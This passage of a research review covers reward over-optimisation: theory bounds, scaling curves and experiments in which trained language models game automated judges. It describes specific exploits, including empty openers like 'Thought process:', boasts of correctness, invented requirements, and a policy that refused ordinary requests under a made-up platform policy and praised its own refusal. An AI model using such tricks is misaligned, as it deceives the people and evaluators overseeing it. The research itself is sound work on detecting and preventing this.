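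Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one rewrite in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy produces such rewrites 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, and its KL from the starting model is about 0.15 nats, which is roughly 0.01 × ln(10,000,000) less a small saving on the other 99%. A higher threshold reduces the KL further. If the policy writes a rewrite scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average again rises by at least 10 points, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are all errors, true quality barely changes. This strategy fails when scores are normally distributed, because extreme rewrites become rare so quickly that the KL needed to reach them grows faster than the score gained.

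The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open preference models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They then searched the larger model directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible text, so rare extreme scores may still exist. A classifier cannot fail in this particular way because its score has an upper limit.

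A different penalty helps if the score has heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability much more. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio between a rewrite's new and old probabilities. For the policy above that produces one-in-a-billion rewrites 1% of the time, it is 11.5 nats, against 0.15 for KL. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the score gain for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, though the family does not include tails as heavy as 1/t³. In their analysis, the score gain from best-of-n sampling is limited too, since 16 samples will almost never include a one-in-a-billion text.

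They tested the idea by using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes answers. The reward came from a preference model whose scores they had raised to a high power to make the tails heavier, and they used a stronger preference model's score to estimate true quality. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, while under the Rényi penalties it rose and generally levelled off. However, all the penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi runs were also penalised more strictly.

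### Errors that depend on the text

If ordinary preference models have light tails, heavy-tailed error cannot explain why quality falls in ordinary training. Kwa and colleagues suspect that quality falls because the error and the quality of the text are statistically dependent. One source of this dependence is the drift towards texts unlike those the evaluator was trained on. According to Wang and colleagues, superficial features dominate the score for such texts.

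The preference for long specification lists shows how this can produce a decline. Let z be the number of specifications in a toaster listing, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and suppose z is normally distributed. The evaluator's score is z, and true quality is z − 0.25z², so extra specifications help at first but eventually clutter the listing. The policy that maximizes the score at a given KL raises the average of z by √(2 × KL). At 2 nats, the score has gained 2 points and quality has gained 1, its peak. At 8 nats, the score has gained 4 points and quality is back where it started. At 10 nats, quality is about 0.5 below the start. The curve has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n experiments.

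A developer cannot detect the peak at 2 nats from the score alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that quality may start to fall before the proxy stops improving, so a developer needs separate evidence of quality to know when to stop.

Quality can fall even if the evaluator has no systematic bias. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normal with variance 1. The evaluator scores texts exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and otherwise adds a random error with mean zero and variance 4. The texts that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. This drops to 0.57 for a cut-off of 2 and 0.34 for a cut-off of 3, because mediocre texts with large lucky errors come to outnumber excellent texts among those that pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit for extremely high cut-offs as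 0. It is actually 1, but in either case the score keeps rising long after quality has stopped rising.

A good correlation between score and quality on ordinary texts is therefore weak protection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a lower bound on the true improvement that rises with the proxy score and its correlation with quality, and falls as the policy moves away from the starting model. The distance is measured by chi-squared divergence, which, like Rényi divergence, gives heavy weight to large changes in probability. In the earlier example with equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Quality there keeps rising indefinitely if the error is independent, but without that assumption even the strongest guarantee from that correlation holds only up to about 0.6 nats.

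Mroueh's result for best-of-n sampling uses a stronger condition, that the evaluator's error is at most ε on every text. The gain in quality can then fall short of the gain in score by at most 2ε. But adversarial examples are texts on which the error is large, so few evaluators could meet this condition with an ε small enough to be useful.

### How much KL the preference data can support

A developer who trains a preference model has some control over its errors, because more comparisons make it more accurate. Aouad and colleagues worked out how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons. Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which the developer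 chose without knowing anything about their quality. For any policy that uses these comparisons and stays within a KL budget of K,

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the square-root bound again. The second comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the highest-scoring of those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ × √(2 ln N), and here N is about 2pM.

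Suppose one response in a thousand suits a given prompt (p = 0.001). With 30,000 comparisons (M = 30,000), the possible gain reaches its maximum of 2.9 standard deviations at a KL budget of 4.1 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum is 3.6 standard deviations, reached at 6.4 nats. A tenfold increase in comparisons therefore raises the useful budget by about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget in step with ln(pM), since a smaller budget leaves improvement unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Their theorem sets a ceiling on true quality but doesn't predict the decline. And since p is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure, developers can use the formula to scale a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one.

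They checked the result using a 70-billion-parameter preference model as the annotator. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true quality it reached. For the smallest model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve in ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, although √(ln M) was significantly better for the larger models when the labels had no noise. Returns therefore clearly diminish sharply, but the exact form of the curve is less certain.

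These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The result also applies only to evaluators trained on comparisons, so a developer whose evaluator is a search engine or a prompted chatbot has no value of M to use in the formula.

### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues asked when an imperfect proxy can do no harm. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

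An evaluator that ranks every text correctly can still be hacked. Suppose there are three possible toaster descriptions, with scores of 0, 1 and 10 and true qualities of 0, 9 and 10. A policy that always writes the middle one has an average score of 1 and an average quality of 9. Writing the best one 20% of the time and the worst one 80% of the time doubles the average score to 2 but reduces the average quality to 2. This can happen because averages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order, and policies can mix texts in any proportion. Over all randomised policies, the only unhackable proxies are therefore constant ones and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

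Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite list of policies that behave differently, such as ten saved versions of a rewriter, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. The evaluator a developer happens to have may not be one of these proxies.

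Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either one, and a tiny loss of quality counts the same as a disastrous one. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low score and high quality makes a proxy hackable, although optimising the score is unlikely to lead there. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares policies to a base policy, is less strict. The stricter result still implies that safety has to come from limiting the policies or the optimisation, since almost any useful proxy is hackable.

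### What limits an outsider

A developer can enforce a KL budget by raising β or stopping the run. An outsider who trains a rewriter against someone else's evaluator controls both β and the length of the run, and can set β to zero. The evaluator's owner sees only the finished texts and cannot measure the rewriter's KL. The square-root bound still holds for the outsider's rewriter, but the outsider decides how large the KL inside the square root can be. Other limits may still apply, and theory supports some of them better than others.

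**The meaning constraint.** An honest seller, or a platform that compares listings with the manufacturer's data, rules out rewrites that change the facts. If N rewrites remain and the starting model is equally likely to produce any of them, the KL cannot exceed ln(N). This limit can still be very large. A listing with 20 places where the seller can choose among ten synonyms has 10²⁰ versions, so the KL could reach 46 nats, far more than a cautious developer would allow. No general theorem limits how much the permitted rewrites can raise the score, although certified robustness proves for some classifiers that no edit of a specified kind can change the verdict. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against treating a limit on edits as if it were a KL penalty, because the effect of a small visible edit still has to be tested. It also notes that a hard constraint can sometimes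 remove an exploit more directly than a penalty. For example, a platform that checks every guarantee against the manufacturer's records removes the invented five-year guarantee.

The best-of-n formula limits how much an outsider can gain by sampling from a fixed model and keeping the best result. With sub-Gaussian scores, 16 queries allow a gain of at most 1.9 standard deviations, and 76,800 queries, the number sent to the judge in each run by Lyu and colleagues, allow at most 4.5. The formula does not cover an outsider who learns from each reply. Suppose a listing's score is the sum of 20 choices of wording, each of which adds or subtracts one point, and the starting model makes each choice at random. The best of 21 random listings will score at most about 9 points on average. Someone who starts from one listing and changes a single choice at a time will know the best wording for all 20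 after 21 queries, and can then write a listing that scores 20. Reinforcement learning is closer to this second method, because each update uses information from earlier scores.

**The precision of the scores.** Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that covers learning from the evaluator's replies. It limits the expected score of a selected text by the amount of information that the selection carries about the scores. In the sub-Gaussian case, the bound resembles an older one in which the gain is at most σ × √(2 × information). If the evaluator gives one of m possible replies, q queries reveal at most q × ln(m) nats, even if each query depends on earlier replies. A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most 0.69 nats, while a score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places reveals up to 6.9, so rounding the score to a verdict cuts the bound on the gain by a factor of about three for the same number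 of queries.

The information bound is loose, however. With twenty yes-or-no replies, it allows a gain of 5.3 standard deviations, slightly more than the 4.5 that the perfect listing achieves in the wording example. The bound also assumes that the outsider starts with no idea which texts score well. Someone who already knows that LLM judges tend to score a confident tone higher has an advantage that limiting replies does not remove. The bound of Aouad and colleagues would also cover an outsider who sees only M pairwise verdicts, but only if the outsider chose the pairs in advance and one text's quality gave no information about another's.

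A trained rewriter exploits such clues. A phrase that raises the toaster's rank will probably raise a kettle's too, so queries about one product help the outsider with the next. Even with a limit of ten queries per listing, a seller with 10,000 listings can collect 100,000 replies to train on.

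## Experiments that track the score and the true quality together

Theory shows that quality can fall while a score keeps rising, but it does not predict when this will happen in a particular training run, so researchers have to measure quality repeatedly as the policy trains. Human raters are too slow and expensive for this, so most experiments measure quality with a stronger model or an answer key. The policies in these experiments write answers, summaries or solutions, and none of them rewrites a given text.

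### A model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues established the design that later experiments followed, using a large preference model in place of human annotators. This "gold model" had 6 billion parameters. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. They used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, while the gold model scored the policy's answers without influencing the training.

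The gold model defines quality in this setup, so any gap between the two scores comes from the proxy's failure to copy it. The experiment cannot show what people would think of the answers. A trick that raises both scores without making the answer better counts as a real improvement, which is a serious risk when both are language models that learned from similar text. The gold model's labels are also more consistent than human ones, because it always picks the answer with the higher score. Aouad and colleagues tested whether this matters by making their gold model's choices partly random, which changed about a third of the labels. Quality still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way. This suggests that random disagreement among annotators is not a serious problem, but the test did not cover biases that annotators share.

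A few months before Gao and colleagues, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a design that stayed closer to human judgement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only as a check. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the checking model gave lower scores. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. However, both models learned from the same kind of annotator, so if those annotators favoured confident answers, both models would score such answers higher. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same ways.

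Bai and colleagues also saw over-optimisation in the answers themselves. Many of their earlier policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as urging any user who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. The researchers attributed this to training too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

In their training curves, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, as in the theoretical bound. Their explanation is that, near the starting model, a small change in the policy raises the score in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the KL in proportion to the square of that size.

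### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues therefore plotted their results against d = √KL. They found that the gold score, measured from its starting value, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how quickly quality rises and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

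| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain in quality at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

A small error in the fitted constants can put the predicted reinforcement learning peak far from the real one. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, the reinforcement learning peak moves from 55 to 403 nats, while the best-of-n peak moves from 2.25 to 4.

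The best-of-n curve has stronger support than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning curve because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but it cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size and only β changed, so a larger proxy mainly shrank the term that lowers the gold score. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

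Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the smaller one exploited its evaluator about as much as the larger one. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

A KL penalty did not help either. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty seemed more useful in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where a 1.5-billion-parameter judge graded answers to school mathematics problems and was given the correct answers. Without a penalty, the grades rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the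 policy filled its answers with brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, while the later experiment followed them over the course of training. A penalty that works like early stopping would help only in the later experiment's comparison.

### Training without a separate evaluator

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known of the methods that skip the preference model and train the policy directly on pairs of texts. It uses the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which implies that a text's score is β × ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, not Gao and colleagues' constant. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the preference model's score. Training then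 makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, without an evaluator.

Over-optimisation still occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, quality rose and then fell. Many of the loosely constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the same form as their best-of-n curve.

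Policy size made a clear difference this time. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model over-optimised much less, and hardly at all with IPO. The smaller models also relied more on length. These results need not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because direct methods use the policy's own probabilities as the score, so a smaller policy is also a smaller evaluator.

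### LLM judges with checklists

The same rise and fall appears when the evaluator is a general instruction-following language model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks with their own rubrics.

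In the medical run with the largest policy, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not cause these declines, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could mislead them.

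A stronger training judge reduces one kind of error, undeserved credit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such evaluators, describes a medical run in which a weak judge gave credit for more and more criteria. The undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

But the rubric itself can be at fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy trained under a strong judge with its starting model. Three frontier models using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the rubric. The rubric rewarded complete coverage and did little to penalise wordiness, factual drift or irrelevance. Choosing a gold standard therefore means choosing the judge's instructions as well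 as the model.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which the gold judge's scores were misleading. They compared judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score with judges that give the score immediately. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They used these grades to turn Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, into judges. They also trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for scores close to the gold judge's.

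Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights tested.

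With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. Based on these scores alone, reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem.

The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to score well by refusing requests. It claimed that a platform policy forbade the task, made up a policy to match, marked its response as finished and added an assessment that praised the refusal. When a user asked for an essay on good habits, the model refused in this way, and the gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They had already instructed the judge to mark down answers designed to win a high score, and rewording the instructions several more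 times did not help.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, which by definition scores 50%. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, many of which are technical.

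Liu and colleagues then trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Its outputs contained invented requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer might not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them. The two Qwen policies trained on single-answer judges scored lower on the benchmark, which suggests that the starting model matters.

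A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' results under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
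| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

The result depended on training the small judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that such detailed supervision can be critical for training a judge. This supervision may also pass on the gold judge's weaknesses, in which case a trick that works on the small judge will tend to work on the larger gold judge too.

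These results make a rising gold score hard to interpret, since it may reflect better answers or a weakness that both judges share. A gold score that falls while the proxy score rises is much clearer evidence of reward hacking. Using a gold judge from a different model family should reduce the risk of a shared weakness, although the experiment gives little indication of how much. GPT-4.1 had no role in the training, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. In this experiment, reading a sample of the outputs revealed the problem immediately.

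### Answer keys as the measure of quality

Invented claims can't change whether an answer matches an answer key. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used an answer key to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

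When the policy was trained against Skywork, a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator, its average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When it was trained against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen evaluator, its score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which suits an evaluator built to locate the first error. The single sentence scored well under this rule because it contained no mathematics and therefore no errors.

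They also measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. On new problems, the starting model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641. When another model rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average dropped to 0.472. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest survived rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that little of it can have come from correct solutions.

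Before any training, rephrasing ordinary solutions changed their scores by only 0.02 on average, although that test used a larger Skywork model. A developer who checked only ordinary texts might have concluded that style did not affect the evaluator's scores.

The hacking was probably worse because the problems were so hard. The policy could solve almost none of them, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. By contrast, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a calibrated judge, and it started at 72% accuracy and showed no sign of hacking.

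*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar decline in a model that answers legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy score rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger comparison of 320 questions, 141 answers that had been right before training were wrong afterwards, and only four went from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL at step 45 was only about 0.007 nats, which would not have alarmed anyone watching the log. GRPO software often reports KL per token, however, so the figure for a whole answer may be much higher.

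### Do the policies also fool people?

In all these experiments, the policy fooled an automated evaluator. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human preferences (RLHF) can lead a policy to fool human evaluators too. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

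After training, people approved of the story answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, and of the programs by 14.3 points, but correctness barely changed. The share of readers who accepted a wrong answer about a story rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training.

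Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 before the policy read them. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not get the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being true. When they reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

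They then repeated one of the story experiments with a newer policy that reasoned step by step, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. Next, they shortened the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model, but kept the other changes. The policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing information therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the decline in accuracy also depended on something else, perhaps the older model.

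Fluri, Chandna and Carroll retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human readers. For the programming task, they showed that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but not that this caused the result. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. But their human readers had a passage to consult, and the reward model did not. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, but the claim that ordinary training causes this now has much weaker support.

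### From writing answers to rewriting texts

Quality should also rise and then fall when a model is trained to rewrite text. This pattern appears with preference models, LLM judges and direct methods. It probably occurs because evaluators make errors on unfamiliar texts, and that does not depend on whether the policy started from a source text. However, quality should peak at a different KL, because Gao and colleagues' constants describe their own models, and versions of one product description differ less than free answers to a question.

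A small rewriter should also be able to exploit a much larger evaluator. Tiwari and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy got perfect scores from an evaluator nearly five times its size, and an 8-billion-parameter policy exploited gpt-oss-120b.

Requiring the rewrite to preserve the original meaning would block some of the tricks. A refusal or an empty opening sentence has little in common with the original text, so even a crude similarity check would reject it. Invented requirements and self-praise are harder to stop, because a rewriter can add them while leaving the rest of the text intact.

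Fluri, Chandna and Carroll regard the missing story in Wen and colleagues' experiment as a bug. It may also be the most relevant detail, because many rewriters train under similar conditions. Their evaluators, like the shopping assistant, never see the original text.

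## Experiments on which flaw is found first, and how soon

Many LLM judges accept answers that contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. A judge with 72 billion parameters compared each answer with a reference solution, and the policy learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". They then tested ten such answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of problems, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 54% of the school problems in GSM8K, and Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 58% of a harder set. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool, since within one model family those with 7 and 14 billion parameters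 accepted fewer of these answers than those with 32 and 72 billion.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested 13 kinds of trick, including stray symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. After about 450 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against this judge was earning rewards for a lone "{" or for long strings of nonsense. The same judge before fine-tuning was less accurate but was not exploited in this way during the same training, even though it accepted gibberish 21% of the time, twice as often as the fine-tuned version.

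A developer therefore cannot tell from a list of a judge's flaws which one a policy will exploit. Even if a judge accepts gibberish every time, a policy that never produces gibberish will not learn to exploit that flaw.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a number that anyone can calculate before training. For each pattern, they define

exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), p is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist mainly of the pattern, and FPR is the false-positive rate, here the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards to expect from the pattern in each step. They predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

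They studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues' collection and one from Zhao and colleagues'. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering mathematics problems, and only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched a pattern. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policies later exploited first. Three control runs without any intervention showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

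Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once. Together the patterns made up about a quarter of the data. The experiment can show which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but little about how a policy would find a flaw unaided.

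The 36 main runs used seven judges, all of which had access to the correct answer. Twenty-four runs tested four judges on an easy and a hard set of problems, nine tested three more on the hard set, and the other three were the controls. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted outputs had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

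Lyu and colleagues calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying its false-positive rate by how often the policy wrote it. Policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither factor.

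Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy exploits a given pattern at all. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks the exploited pattern higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. The 12 successes also started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations.

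Six further runs are more convincing. In each, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In one run, the first pattern was the boast "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", and the second was "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", with no theorems after it.

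| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 2.16% | 61% | 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61 ≈ 3.4 |
| Promise of proof | 0.39% | 90% | 256 × 0.0039 × 0.90 ≈ 0.9 |

The policy exploited the boast first, at step 50, although testing the judge alone would have suggested the promise of proof. In all six runs, exposure correctly identified the pattern that the policy exploited first, including two runs in which the policy had initially written that pattern less often than its rival.

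### How soon

If a pattern takes over after a roughly fixed number of undeserved rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the time it needs. The main runs fit this well. A curve through the 12 first takeovers gives

step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03.

For the boast, with an exposure of 3.37, the formula gives step 81, and Lyu and colleagues' 90% range ran from step 43 to step 151. The boast took over at step 50, within that range but earlier than predicted. Takeovers came early in all six two-pattern runs, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because the winning patterns spread faster once training had begun. The number of rewards before a takeover was not fixed either, ranging from 234 to 804 in the main runs. A developer can use the formula to estimate whether a takeover will take dozens of steps or hundreds, but not much more precisely than that.

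In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, or about two undeserved rewards per step, took over. This may explain why Huang and colleagues' policy did not exploit the original judge, which they suspected was because the policy was not strong enough. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both judges and found that the judges differed greatly in how often they accepted the exact strings the policies used. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. Averages over a family of symbols had hidden this gap. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. They exploited the original judge in one run, the only one in which its highest exposure passed 1.92.

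The formula also implies that sampling more responses per step should make hacking start earlier. *SimHack* (2026) reports that sampling more answers per problem could lead to earlier hacking in programming tasks.

### Why only hard problems led to hacking

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the base model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if the model solved it five to seven times. They ran 12 matched pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, a pattern took over on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns did not spread on the easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4.

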